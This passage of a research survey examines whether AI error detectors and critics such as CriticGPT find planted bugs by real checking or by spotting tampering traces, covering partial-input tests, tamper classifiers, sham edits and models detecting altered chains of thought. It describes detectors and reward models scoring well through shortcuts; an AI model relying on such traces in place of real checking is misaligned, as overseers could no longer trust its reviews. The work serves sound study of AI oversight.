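Strong models create the opposite difficulty because they can sometimes reconstruct the hidden input. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models only the answer choices from multiple-choice questions. All 12 scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, a set of school science questions.

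Balepur, Desai and Rudinger read 180 of the models' written reasoning traces to see how they answered without the question. In some traces, the models used shallow cues, such as picking the only number with a 5 in it. More often they recalled relevant facts, ruled out statements that were false regardless of the question, or tried to work out the question. When a model guessed the question on ARC, its guess matched the real one in meaning 83% of the time if it then answered correctly and 9% of the time if it answered wrongly. Written traces don't reliably show how a model reached its answer, although these passed several standard checks. The models may also have seen some of the questions in training.

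*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), a tool for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, has models answer from the choices alone and then write down what they think the question was. It reports a shortcut only if the models choose the right answer and their guessed question differs in meaning from the real one. GPT-5 judged whether the two questions matched, and it agreed with human annotators 82% of the time.

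The rule could be useful for critics. Anyone who sees a function called `best_window` that slides a window along a list can guess the task and then notice that the loop stops too early. A tester could have the critic state the task before it judges the code. If the stated task is right, the critic may have found the error legitimately. If the critic cannot identify the task but still flags the loop, it is more likely to have detected a trace of the tampering.

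### Hiding the task from an error detector

The meaning of a detector's score on partial input depends on which planted errors should be undetectable without the hidden part. If the user's request is hidden, a detector can still recognize a program that crashes on every input as wrong, but it can't tell whether a program that sorts a list in ascending order is wrong, because the user may have wanted something else.

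| Hidden from the detector | Errors that should become undetectable | Errors that can stay visible |
|---|---|---|
| The task description | Solving a different problem, ignoring a requested limit | Crashes, endless loops, code that contradicts its own comments |
| The rest of the program, leaving one line | Wrong loop bounds, use of the wrong variable | Syntax errors, division by a written-out zero |
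| The document that a summary is based on | Invented figures, swapped names | Impossible dates, contradictions within the summary |
| The answer, leaving only the task | All of them | None |

In the last row, the detector sees only the task. If it can still predict whether someone tampered with the answer, the tamperer must have favoured certain tasks, such as those with long solutions, which offer more places for a bug. Including both a clean and a tampered answer for every task rules this out.

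For the other rows, the right baseline is usually above 50%. Suppose a share v of the tampered answers contain an error that a careful reader could prove from the visible part. A detector that flags exactly those answers catches a share v of the tampered answers and raises no false alarms, so its balanced accuracy is ½ + v/2. If v is 30%, checking the visible part for provable errors can reach 65%. A partial-input detector that scores 80% got the other 15 points from traces or from good guesses about the hidden part. The developers can estimate v by giving reviewers a sample of tampered answers without the tasks and asking them to prove that each one is wrong.

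*Tampered ML* shows why this estimate matters. Each pair of experiment designs comes with a research context that states the question or hypothesis, and a tester could hide that context. A metric that doesn't fit the claim should then be hard to spot, while training on the held-out test data is a flaw under any claim. However, Ebadian and colleagues required every original design to make sense on its own, so the designs probably repeat much of the context. A model could therefore do well without the context even if the dataset had no artifacts.

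A stricter design avoids the estimate by pairing each answer with two task descriptions, one that makes it right and one that makes it wrong. For example, the version of `best_window` that ends at `n - 1` is correct if the task says to ignore the last number in the list and k is smaller than the list's length. With this design, a detector that sees only the code can't do better than 50%. But someone has to write the second description, and it may contain traces instead, as in the first altered dataset of Feng and colleagues.

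Research on reward models, which score other models' answers, gives some idea of how well a detector can do without seeing the task when no errors have been planted. In one experiment in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a reward model picked the best of 16 solutions that a language model had written for each maths problem. This raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 64.4% to 66.5%. With the problem hidden, the reward model still raised it to 66.1%.

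Xu and colleagues see this as a defect, because the reward model seems to judge whether a solution is internally consistent rather than whether it answers the question. Another explanation is that a solution usually repeats the numbers in the problem, so an error in the working is visible without the problem statement. The reward models were not simply ignoring the problem, since they responded when the researchers replaced its numbers with random ones. On either explanation, a detector can perform almost as well without the task even when the data contains no tampering artifacts.

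In that experiment, the reward models were trained to judge solutions with the problem in view, and the researchers removed it only at test time. This measures how much a trained detector depends on the problem. Training a new detector without the problem is a better way to look for artifacts, because it measures how well errors in the dataset can be detected from the solutions alone. Removing the problem only at test time also gives the detector an input in an unfamiliar form, which can change the score by itself. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, reduce this effect by replacing every word or word fragment of a question with a mask symbol, which keeps the layout of the prompt the same.

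### Planted errors in the logs of AI agents

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) runs a partial-input test on planted errors. The data are logs of a language model carrying out a task step by step, and the detector has to name the step where things went wrong. One benchmark, Who&When Pro, plants an error by adding an instruction to the model's prompt at one step and then letting the model continue. Finding the error should often require reading other parts of the log. In one example, the model prepares to put a book in its place because "the book has been accounted for", although it had noted one step earlier that the book was not there.

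Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier on word and word-pair frequencies. It scored each step without access to the task or the other steps, and they took the highest-scoring step as its answer. On 311 logs from a text-based game, it found the planted error every time, while GPT-4.1, which was given the whole log, found 58.8%. On 3,276 logs from another system, the classifier found 95.2% from the model's reasoning at each step. The words it relied on most in the game included "already", "so" and "now". Some planted steps contained stock phrases such as "repetitive loop", but deleting these phrases lowered its accuracy only to 98.4%.

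They caution that the planted steps may state the mistake plainly enough for a careful reader to see it, and that their tests can't distinguish this from traces of the injection. Some steps do, such as one in which the model argues that a CD will do in place of a cellphone. But this can't easily account for all 311. In 42 of the logs, the planted error is a false memory, such as a claim to have seen an object earlier, which a reader can check only against the earlier steps. The classifier found these too, so it probably relied on the wording of the false claims.

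The game logs contain a tampering artifact by any definition. The steps that the builders generated after planting the error contain no reasoning, so the model's reasoning stops right after the error. An even cruder test, which picks the last step with any reasoning, is right in 310 of the 311 logs without using the wording of any step.

Another benchmark in the same study, AFTraj, mixes planted errors with errors the models made on their own. A classifier that saw only the current step found 65.7% of the 108 planted errors in the test set but only 20.0% of the 55 natural ones. GPT-4.1, which saw everything up to that step, found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. Each found 82 errors in total, so the combined score hid this difference.

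Part of this difference may come from the subject matter, because all the coding failures were planted and most of the natural failures came from the benchmark's agentic tasks, which are separate from coding and mathematics. Among the 68 agentic failures in the test set, the classifier's advantage on planted errors shrank from 45.7 points to 12.5, which could be chance. Xu and Gao therefore ran a larger experiment on 468 agentic failures, comparing a classifier that read the words of each step with one that saw only features such as the step's position and length. Reading the words raised accuracy on planted errors from 44.6% to 64.2% but slightly lowered it on natural errors, from 63.1% to 58.1%.

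## Classifiers trained to tell tampered outputs from untouched ones

A tamper classifier is trained only to tell tampered outputs from untouched ones. It is given the whole input, unlike the models in partial-input tests, and its task is easier than a critic's because it doesn't have to name the bug. If it can't detect tampering, a critic trained on the same data probably isn't relying on traces of tampering. OpenAI ran this check in 2024 on the bugs that contractors had planted for CriticGPT.

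### How CriticGPT learned from planted bugs

CriticGPT was a model of the GPT-4 family that reviewed code written by ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues took tasks from ChatGPT's training pipeline, kept answers in which at least half the lines were Python, and cut each down to its largest block of code. Contractors then inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one as if they had found it while reviewing a colleague's work.

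McAleese and colleagues also told the contractors to try each bug on a critic and check that the critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They didn't strictly enforce this rule, but they report that it made the bugs noticeably harder to find for both critics and the researchers themselves. They replaced the critic twice while collecting data, so contractors tried many bugs on ordinary ChatGPT and many others on an early CriticGPT.

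Next, the same contractor compared four critiques of the tampered code. Three came from models, and the fourth was a "gold" critique made from the contractor's own bug descriptions. Contractors scored each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it caught the planted bug, whether it missed any other severe problem and how good it was overall. They tended to score their own critiques higher than independent raters did, though they sometimes preferred a model's.

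OpenAI used the overall rankings to train a reward model, and used that model's scores to train the critic. It then added a search that runs when the critic is used. The search makes the critic start a comment by quoting a passage from the answer, continues the most promising drafts and picks the best of 28 candidates. The score includes an adjustable bonus for each quoted passage, so a developer can choose how long the critiques are.

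### Bugs that have to get past a critic

Testing planted bugs against a critic removes easy errors, but whether it also removes traces of tampering depends on the critic. Ordinary ChatGPT had not been trained on the contractors' bugs, so it probably had not learned to recognize the patterns in them. A bug could get past it and still carry a trace that a trained detector would easily catch. The early CriticGPT had been trained on planted bugs. If it had learned to detect a trace, a contractor who left that trace would have seen it catch the bug and might have tried something else.

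The rule was lenient, however. If a critic catches a bug with probability p on each independent attempt, it misses the bug at least once in three attempts with probability 1 − p³. A bug caught 80% of the time therefore passes about 49% of the time, and a contractor can try again if it fails. Subtler errors also make any remaining trace of tampering more useful to a detector.

### The tamper classifiers

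McAleese and colleagues describe their tamper classifiers in an appendix. They wanted to confirm that there was no trivial way to spot the inserted bugs, and to follow up on work by Saunders and colleagues, who had asked whether a model that can recognise a poor answer can also point out the flaw. If a classifier recognised more bad answers than a critic could explain, that would suggest the model could detect flaws that the critic didn't report.

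The classifiers were language models of various sizes, trained on pairs of good and bad code to estimate the probability that a piece of code was good. The researchers added a large amount of other good and bad code from a variety of sources, and adjusted the mixture to get the best results at telling tampered code from untampered.

This kind of check works for any two groups of examples. In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) label each example with its group, shuffle the examples, train a classifier on one part and measure its accuracy on the rest. If both groups come from the same distribution, accuracy on n test examples varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). Accuracy well above that range means the groups differ.

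A result near 50% is less informative. Lopez-Paz and Oquab's approximate formula gives the chance of detecting a real difference. With 1,000 test examples and the usual 5% significance level, that chance is about 94% for a classifier whose true accuracy is 55%, but only about 35% if its true accuracy is 52%. In simulations, Rosenblatt, Benjamini and Gilron (*Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*, 2016) found that accuracy detects differences less often than statistics designed for comparing groups. They suspect this is partly because accuracy uses the data inefficiently. More test examples help with both problems, but not if the classifier is too weak to learn the difference.

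In OpenAI's experiment, small classifiers did poorly on a balanced test, and accuracy rose smoothly with classifier size. McAleese and colleagues graph the results but give no accuracy figures in the text.

The small models' poor results are good evidence against a crude trace that runs through the whole dataset. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) finds crude traces in an older benchmark, where some bugs planted by GPT-4 include text that refers to the bug. In one, a variable called `unclosedString` holds text about introducing a bug. If contractors had regularly done something like this, or had always used different spacing, even a small classifier should have learned it. A rarer trace could have escaped notice. By the total variation bound, a blatant trace in 5% of tampered answers would raise the accuracy of a classifier that otherwise guesses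 by at most 2.5 percentage points.

The improvement with size is harder to interpret because it has two possible explanations. Larger models are better at finding bugs, and a classifier that has found the bug can infer the tampering. Larger models are also better at detecting subtle traces. One might connect an unused `n` with a loop several lines further down. It might also detect that a line is not what ChatGPT would have written, since every planted bug was a person's edit to a model's answer, and a large model of the same family can predict fairly well how ChatGPT would have continued. The experiment therefore rules out a trivial trace, but not one that only a large model such as CriticGPT could detect.

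The outside code that the researchers added to the training data couldn't contain the contractors' traces, so it would have pushed the classifiers towards judging whether code is correct. However, the researchers chose the mixture that worked best for spotting tampering. If traces had been very useful, a mixture with less outside code would probably have worked better.

McAleese and colleagues also report in the appendix that critics still caught the inserted bug around 54% of the time in the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong. In general, the classifier's scores did not predict the critics' performance especially well. If the critics had mostly relied on the same trace as the classifier, they should have failed where it failed.

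It would help to know how often the same critics caught bugs in the other nine tenths. If they caught 60%, the bugs that the classifier missed were hardly any harder for them, but if they caught 95%, the critics and the classifier tended to struggle with the same bugs. McAleese and colleagues tentatively conclude that training a classifier was not enough to extract the model's knowledge, because critics succeeded in so many cases where the classifier failed. That also makes the classifier a weaker test for artifacts, since it may miss traces that a critic can use, just as it missed bugs that a critic could describe.

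Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest examining such a classifier's most confident correct predictions as well as its accuracy, because those predictions show where the two groups differ most. Someone can read the tampered answers it flagged most confidently and use the contractors' descriptions to judge whether the bug or something else distinguishes them from untouched answers.

### Longer answers

Answer length is a possible cue that requires no understanding of code. In the critic's training data, tampered answers averaged 396 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), while unmodified ones averaged 313. The longest 5% of tampered answers exceeded 660 tokens, compared with 547 for unmodified answers. If the lengths roughly follow bell curves, a rule that calls every answer over 355 tokens tampered would be right about 61% of the time on a set with equal numbers of each.

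The editing can't account for all of this, because the questions also differ in length, averaging 110 and 92 tokens, and contractors edited only the answers. So the tampered answers belong to somewhat different tasks from the unmodified ones. If contractors simply preferred longer programs, pairing every tampered answer with its original would largely remove the difference.

These lengths are from the critics' data. The classifiers trained on a different mixture, and if each pair was an answer before and after tampering, length would have helped them very little. The report that small models "struggle" doesn't settle whether length helped, because an accuracy of 61% could also count as struggling.

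Answer length is less useful to a critic than to a classifier. Contractors ranked critiques of the same answer against each other, so a critic had to point at the right line, which the answer's length doesn't reveal. At most, a critic could learn to criticize long answers more readily and at greater length. Tampered answers were 26% longer than unmodified ones, and the models' critiques of them were 38% longer. The gap between those figures is small, and a severe bug also gives a reviewer more to write about.

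### How the critic did on natural bugs

If CriticGPT had mainly learned traces, its advantage should have disappeared on bugs that nobody planted. McAleese and colleagues tested it on ChatGPT's own mistakes, which a rater had already caught. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of comparisons, and to human critiques in the same share. These preferences reflect more than bug-finding, though, since OpenAI partly attributes the preference over ChatGPT to CriticGPT producing fewer small complaints and invented problems.

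The results for finding bugs are more mixed. Without the final search step, CriticGPT could be less comprehensive on natural bugs than the production version of ChatGPT, and it had learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues think it was less comprehensive because it had become more cautious about what it claimed and had received less training than ChatGPT. So they also trained a version of ChatGPT with a smaller training budget and a set-up closer to the critic's. CriticGPT beat this version on natural bugs in both precision and recall. This comparison is fairer, and its result is hard to explain if the critic had learned only the traces of planted bugs.

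The gain on planted bugs looks larger. By a rough extrapolation, ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining compute to match CriticGPT on these bugs. McAleese and colleagues give no corresponding figure for natural bugs, so we can't tell how much of this gain carried over.

McAleese and colleagues also trained critics without any tampered code. These critics did much worse on both natural and planted bugs in an automated evaluation that used GPT-4 in place of the human raters. The researchers suspect that the reward model learned from noisier data, since raters agree less without a known bug to refer to. So in this experiment planted bugs helped overall, even for finding natural ones. The critic might still have been better if the same bugs had carried fewer traces.

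The most favourable evidence comes from tasks that mostly didn't involve code. McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique in view, and in 24% of these cases the reviewer agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second raters who worked without critiques marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers to a similar extent. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the first covers only answers that the critic had flagged, and a persuasive critique may sway a reviewer. But no contractor had edited these answers, so the critic can't have been relying on traces of tampering.

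In another experiment with natural errors, McAleese and colleagues paired solutions to hard programming-competition problems, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and gave contractors 20 minutes to choose the right one. Critiques from an early critic didn't significantly help them. The researchers suspect that the bugs were too hard for the critic, because the model had needed many attempts to find a correct solution to such problems, while each critique was a single attempt. The bugs in their main test of natural errors were easier, because a person had already caught every one of them. CriticGPT had evidently learned to find some real bugs, but these experiments don't show how well it found natural bugs that people miss.

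OpenAI has since moved on to a different kind of reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues write that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for practical use. They had people judge the newer reviewer's comments on recent changes to open-source projects. They also track how often programmers within OpenAI act on its comments, and found that they did so 52.7% of the time. Neither measurement uses planted bugs, so tampering artifacts can't inflate the results. But nobody has a list of the bugs in an ordinary code change, and neither measurement counts the bugs the reviewer missed.

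### Eleven programmers

*SWE-Synth* (Pham, Phan and colleagues, 2025) used people instead of a classifier to test whether synthetic bugs could be told from real ones. A language model had made the synthetic bugs while rewriting functions and classes, without being told to break them. Eleven people with Python experience labelled bugs as real or synthetic, drawing on a pool of 200 synthetic bugs and 200 real ones from GitHub. For each bug, they saw the faulty code, a working fix, the error log and a short description written by another model.

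The participants were right in 55% of 377 judgments. If they had all guessed, a result at least this far from 50% would come up about one time in twenty, so they may have noticed a slight difference. They called 65% of the real bugs real, but also 55% of the synthetic ones. Pham and colleagues conclude that people found the synthetic bugs difficult to tell from real ones. That seems right, though part of the reason is that the participants tended to answer "real" for both kinds.

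One advantage of this design over OpenAI's is that both groups of code contain a bug, so a classifier can't tell them apart just by finding the bug. To succeed, it would have to use differences in the type or difficulty of the bugs, or a trace left by planting them.

But the failure of these eleven people is weak evidence about what a trained model could do. Each participant judged about 34 bugs, which is hardly enough to learn the patterns in one language model's bugs. A classifier can train on thousands of labelled examples, and a pattern such as always shortening the last loop becomes visible only across many of them.

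The average may also hide large differences between people. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, a 2025 paper on human detection of machine-written text, reports that research from before ChatGPT found untrained people unreliable at this task, though some individuals were very good. The paper itself finds that frequent ChatGPT users detect machine-written text accurately. One such person among the eleven would have had little effect on the average.

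### Cues that people overlook

People and classifiers also rely on different evidence. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito and Callison-Burch, 2019) compared ways of choosing the next word when a language model writes. Restricting the choice to likely words makes the text look more human, because it avoids the strange words that readers notice, but it also distorts the statistics of the text, which makes detection easy for a classifier. Similarly, if developers revise their instructions until planted bugs look natural to a reviewer, they may remove what the reviewer notices and leave or even strengthen a pattern that only a classifier can measure.

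Such patterns are strong in code. Nirob (2026), in *Whitespaces Don't Lie*, trained classifiers to separate human-written from machine-written code, using a dataset of 600,000 samples. Classifiers using only simple features of style and structure reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.995, slightly better than with features from a pretrained code model. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026) reports 93% accuracy on a similar task, where always choosing the more common label would score 78%. The shape of the code mattered more than its security-related content. A second classifier, trained to identify which of seven models had written a piece of code, was right 48% of the time, compared with 17% for always naming the most common model.

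These classifiers may do worse on code from an unfamiliar model. The classifier in *SIEVE* (2026), a tool for collecting code from GitHub, reached an area under the curve of 0.990 on code from nine language models, but its training data came from the same nine models and the same style of prompt. That is a serious limitation for catching machine-written code in general. But a dataset of planted errors usually has the same tamperer in its training and test data, so an error detector would learn under the conditions in which these classifiers do well.

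The synthetic bugs in SWE-Synth are in functions and classes that a model wrote, while the real bugs come from projects on GitHub. A trained classifier could therefore probably tell many of the synthetic bugs from real ones by style, even though the programmers couldn't. This would matter less for Pham and colleagues than for someone training an error detector, because the repair agents they train on the bugs receive a log of the failed tests and so don't have to decide whether the code is faulty. The style could still help an agent find the faulty function.

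The contractors who produced CriticGPT's data changed only parts of ChatGPT's answers. The edited answers therefore contain much less human code for a classifier to recognise than a whole human-written program does, so the high scores for whole programs don't carry over directly.

Asking a model to imitate human mistakes doesn't reliably hide its style. In *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic* (2026), a language model answered two programming exercises, and a model acting as judge estimated how likely its answers and students' answers were to be machine-written. On the first exercise, the judge gave the machine's code a higher estimate than a student's in about 74% of pairs, counting ties as half, where guessing would give 50%. When the prompt asked for beginner mistakes and poor style, this rose to 82%. On the second exercise, the same request lowered it from 85% to 76%.

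*WitnessGym* compares planted bugs with real ones, using the language models GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judges. The researchers matched 700 of their planted bugs with 700 historical bugs from the same projects that involved edits of similar size. The judges saw two code changes side by side, without labels, and chose the more realistic one. One judge picked the historical bug 51.6% of the time and the other 52.1%.

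Two features make this result more convincing than a bare failure to find a difference. The researchers required the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between 45% and 55%, so a small or noisy experiment couldn't have passed. They also added conspicuous artifacts to 100 of the injected bugs, and the judges then chose correctly 92% and 84.5% of the time, which shows that the judges could recognise an obvious trace. OpenAI's classifiers would have been easier to interpret with a similar control, such as testing whether classifiers of each size could find a known, subtle trace in a dataset.

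However, the judges had no training examples, so they could recognise what looks artificial in general but could not learn the patterns typical of this tamperer. They also saw only the changes, not the surrounding programs, so they could not detect any trace that depends on a distant line. A historical change shown from working to buggy is usually a repair in reverse, which may look slightly odd itself. A stricter check would be to train a classifier on some of the 700 pairs, with the surrounding code included, and test it on the others.

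## Experiments that change the trace and keep the error fixed, or the reverse

A tester can learn what a particular error detector responds to by changing the trace, leaving the error alone and running the detector again. A classifier that separates tampered outputs from clean ones doesn't provide this information. In the version of `best_window` with the leftover variable, the tester would replace `len(values) - 1` in the loop with `n - 1`. The function then uses `n` again but still has the same error. If the detector catches fewer functions after this kind of change, it was using the leftover variables.

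The reverse experiment adds the trace to a correct function. The tester writes `range(k, len(values))` in the original `best_window`. The function still returns the right answer, but `n` is now unused. This is a sham edit, a harmless change made in the same way as a planted error. If the detector raises more false alarms on sham edits than on untouched functions, it is treating the trace as a sign of an error.

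### Four versions of each output

Together, the two experiments form a two-by-two design in which each output appears in four versions, with or without the error and with or without the trace. The first three rows of the table show the invented detectors from earlier, which rely on the trace, on skill or on both. The last row shows the invented critic that uses a trace to choose which lines to examine, on the assumption that this critic usually recognises a correct line as correct.

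| The detector uses | Untouched | Sham edit | Error with trace | Error without trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trace | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Its skill | 10% | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Either | 10% | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| The trace to choose lines, skill to judge them | few | few | 40% | 5% |

An ordinary test on planted errors covers only the "untouched" and "error with trace" columns, where a detector that responds only to the trace gets a perfect score. Such a detector would also flag the sham edits, which leave a trace but add no error. Comparing a detector's results on untouched outputs and on errors without a trace shows how well it can detect errors by checking the work.

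The critic in the last row would pass a test that used only sham edits, because it checks the suspicious line and finds no error. Its dependence on the trace appears only when the tester removes the trace from a real error. So a low false alarm rate on sham edits is good evidence that a classifier doesn't rely on the trace, but weaker evidence for a critic.

### Edits that can't be hidden

Removing an unused variable is easy, but sometimes the trace is the edit itself, such as a name that looks out of place in its passage. *ChainCheck* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) includes three of the four versions for an error of this kind. Its detectors judge whether a set of passages contains everything needed to answer a question. Suppose the question is where the director of a film was born. One passage names the director as Lee, and another gives Lee's birthplace. Changing Lee to Park in only the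 second passage breaks the chain. Making the same change in both passages is a sham edit, because the passages still lead to an answer. The fourth version, a broken chain with no edit, is missing because the researchers had no way to make one.

Several detectors were trained on the MuSiQue question collection to tell original sets from broken ones. The simplest, a small classifier that reads one layer of a language model, scored the original above the broken version in 97% of pairs. But where a valid sham edit was available, it scored the sham edit above the broken version only 47.5% of the time, no better than guessing. It seemed to have learned only to detect changed names. The other trained detectors could recognise broken sets to some extent, but all of them scored the original above the sham edit in at least 81% of pairs, although both sets were complete.

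The simple classifier's result depended on how much editing the sham involved. The sham edit changed two passages and the broken version only one, so a detector that penalizes edits would score the broken version higher. On a further 122 MuSiQue questions, the classifier scored the sham edit higher only about 30% of the time. Han and colleagues then edited both passages of the broken version as well, giving each a different new name, and the figure rose to 68%. The classifier could apparently detect some broken chains. The two versions still aren't perfectly matched, because the new broken version introduces two new names and the sham edit only one.

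A later experiment, on 2,214 pairs from another collection, HotpotQA, also addresses this by using two substitute names, say Park and Cruz, to make four edited sets. Two are complete (Park in both passages, or Cruz in both) and two are broken (Park then Cruz, or Cruz then Park). Every edited passage appears once in a complete set and once in a broken one, so a detector that scores each passage separately and adds the scores can't do better than chance.

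Han and colleagues confirmed this with a language model that measured only how probable the text of each passage was. It separated originals from broken sets almost perfectly, with an area under the curve of 0.997, but scored exactly at chance on the crossed sets. The 11 systems they were evaluating, five of them untrained language models, scored the complete set higher between 81% and 98% of the time. All 11 also gave broken sets a lower score if a second passage had been edited. They were therefore using both the mismatch and the traces. (Noticing the mismatch takes little reasoning, since a program that just checks whether the two names match gets a perfect score.)

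The same arrangement is possible in code when two lines have to agree. In `best_window`, one could change the last loop to `range(k + 1, n + 1)` and the line inside it to `total += values[i - 1] - values[i - 1 - k]`. The function is still correct with both changes, but either change alone breaks it. Neither line alone then gives any information about whether the function is correct, as with the first two values in the XOR task.

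Sham edits need as much checking as planted errors. Han and colleagues checked theirs with a program, which rejected 125 of 463 candidates with real names because the swap had changed how the words of a passage matched the question. In code, the tester can at least rerun the tests to confirm that a sham edit is harmless.

### A harmless passage in the same place

Sham edits can also serve as a control within a benchmark. In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models can find an error in a long answer. They had a language model answer 100 instructions at eight lengths, from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They then inserted false or harmful statements into one copy of each answer, about one per thousand tokens, and similar but true or harmless statements at the same positions in a second copy. A reward model should prefer the second copy.

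Both copies contain inserted text, so a reward model cannot choose correctly just by penalising the interruption. It has to respond to some difference between the inserted passages. That difference can still include an artifact, because the harmful passages came from a list of predefined phrases. A model could learn to recognise those phrases, or react to alarming words.

Across 7,200 pairs, GPT-4o was less accurate on longer answers and when the error was in the middle. A smaller reward model that outputs only a score was less affected by length but did better when the error came near the end. The sham edits make these patterns easier to interpret, but Huang and colleagues used sham edits in every pair, so the experiment doesn't show how much a visible insertion would have helped the reward models.

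They left out reasoning tasks because inserting an error would disrupt the logical flow. This is a serious gap, since critics often have to check reasoning. Even a true statement inserted into a proof may be a flaw, because the earlier steps don't lead to it and the later ones don't use it. Making the matching edit in one place and placing its consequences in another, as in the crossed design, might work better for reasoning tasks, but someone would have to construct each case carefully.

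A sham edit also has to go through the tamperer's whole procedure. *Seeing the Edit* (2026) compares several versions of 630 photographs edited by image models. It finds that detectors trained on such edits respond mainly to a trace the editing model leaves across the whole image, and less to the edited content. A language model that reprints a whole program to change one line could leave a similarly widespread trace, which sham edits made by hand would lack.

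### Inserting the Amazon rainforest

Two experiments show which cues language models respond to when they haven't been trained on planted errors. In the first, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered the working that a reasoning model writes before it answers (*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*). They tested GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B on graduate-level science questions, a broader multiple-choice test and problems from a mathematics competition.

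The researchers changed the texts in six ways: inserting an irrelevant sentence, deleting one step, deleting the last half, paraphrasing one step, paraphrasing the whole text, or replacing it with another model's reasoning on the same problem. In the detection experiments, they altered about half of the texts and asked the model whether someone had modified its reasoning. Each model was tested both on the complete text, which it saw before answering, and on only the first half, from which it continued the reasoning and then answered.

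Accuracy was mostly a little above 50%, and the difference was often not significant. Even when the last half of the reasoning was missing, most results on the two multiple-choice tests were no better than chance. The models did about as well on other models' reasoning as on their own, which suggests that they were relying on general oddities rather than departures from their own style. Without a warning that tampering was possible, they did not comment on the changes.

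In a separate experiment, Napa and colleagues told the models what kind of change had been made and asked where it was. For a deleted or paraphrased step, accuracy was in the low single digits on the broader test. For the irrelevant sentence, it ranged from 42.5% for GPT-OSS to 89.5% for Qwen.

The irrelevant sentence was always the same one, about the Amazon rainforest and its effect on the climate, and it could appear in the middle of a geometry problem. To check whether this made the insertions easy to detect, Napa and colleagues had a language model write a new sentence for each problem. The new sentence was on topic but did not follow from the reasoning before it. In the condition where the tested model receives half of its reasoning and continues it, accuracy with the new sentences fell to well below 50% for every model.

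A model that always answered "not modified" would score about 50%, and these models scored well below that. Either they flagged unaltered reasoning more often than altered reasoning, or some replies had no usable verdict and counted as wrong. In either case, the models had detected a sentence about a rainforest but had not learned to detect inserted sentences in general.

The choice of insertion matters to someone building an error detector, because a benchmark made with the first sentence would suggest that models can detect interruptions in an argument, while one made with the second would suggest that they can't. Neither sentence has to make the final answer wrong, so the experiment measures detection of tampering, not of errors. It also changes two things at once, because the second sentence both lacks the obvious change of topic and breaks the logic more subtly.

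In the successful cases, Kimi used other cues. It found one paraphrased step because every other step contained the phrase "This means" and this one didn't. Like a sham edit, the paraphrase left a trace without introducing an error. In another case, Kimi detected that the reasoning skipped from option G to option I. These are selected examples, and the low scores for paraphrased and deleted steps show that such successes were rare.

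Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, separate style from content more directly. They placed text in a model's earlier messages and checked whether the model recognised the text as foreign and whether it went along with the opinion in it. When a different model reworded the text, Anthropic's models were much more likely to call it foreign, but the rewording had little consistent effect on whether they went along with the opinion. Whether they did depended mainly on whether the opinion contradicted the model's usual preference. In a further experiment, a software tool had accidentally added hidden formatting tags to some messages. One model mentioned the tags as a clue, and removing them substantially changed how often it called the messages foreign.

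### Asking a model whether it noticed

Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, altered models' answers as they wrote them. Each time a model produced the word "the", a program replaced it with an unrelated word such as "canoe", and the model had to continue from there. Nineteen open-weight models answered 100 simple factual questions with each of 101 substitutes, for a total of 10,100 trials per model. Three language models then classified the answers by majority vote.

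Depending on the model, between 1% and 46% of answers included a comment that a word was out of place, but fewer than 0.1% of all answers mentioned a substitution. The usual explanation was a typo, a joke by the model or a mistake in the user's question. Most answers became incoherent, became repetitive or kept returning to the strange word, though between 12% and 48% still contained the correct answer.

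Cetoli avoided asking the models whether they had detected anything, because models are biased towards answering yes to such questions. If every answer in a test has been altered, a model that always answers yes scores 100%. Mixing in unaltered answers, as Napa and colleagues did, exposes this bias. But asking the question still alerts the model to possible tampering, which it wouldn't normally know about. Wang and colleagues found that warning models in advance increased both correct detections and false alarms.

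A change can also affect a model that says nothing about it. In all 19 of Cetoli's models, the text after a substitution became harder for the model to predict than in an undisturbed answer, and the model with the largest rise in difficulty remarked on a misplaced word in only 13% of its answers. This doesn't prove that the models had recognised the tampering, since a misplaced "canoe" would make any text harder to predict.

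To test whether an error detector uses a trace, a tester should therefore have it check both versions of the output for errors as it normally would and compare the verdicts, without asking it about tampering. A detector can flag an unused variable as suspicious without identifying it as the result of tampering.

The models in both experiments, like the judges in *WitnessGym*, had no training for this task. Napa and colleagues note that further training might improve detection.

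### New templates and a new rewriter

Another way to change the trace is to change who or what does the tampering. Geva and colleagues did this by testing models on examples from annotators who had written none of the training examples. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applies the idea to detectors of altered text. The alterations make a reward model prefer the worse of two answers. One kind adds a short verdict to each answer, such as a warning on the better one and praise on the worse one. The other has GPT-4o paraphrase the words that most affect the reward model's score.

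The detectors are small classifiers that read the reward model's internal activity. One version reads it directly, and the other first uses a sparse autoencoder to split it into many separate features. Since the training and test alterations came from the same source, the detectors might have learned the wording of the templates or GPT-4o's style. So the researchers tested them, without retraining, on five new pairs of templates with entirely different vocabulary and on paraphrases by Claude.

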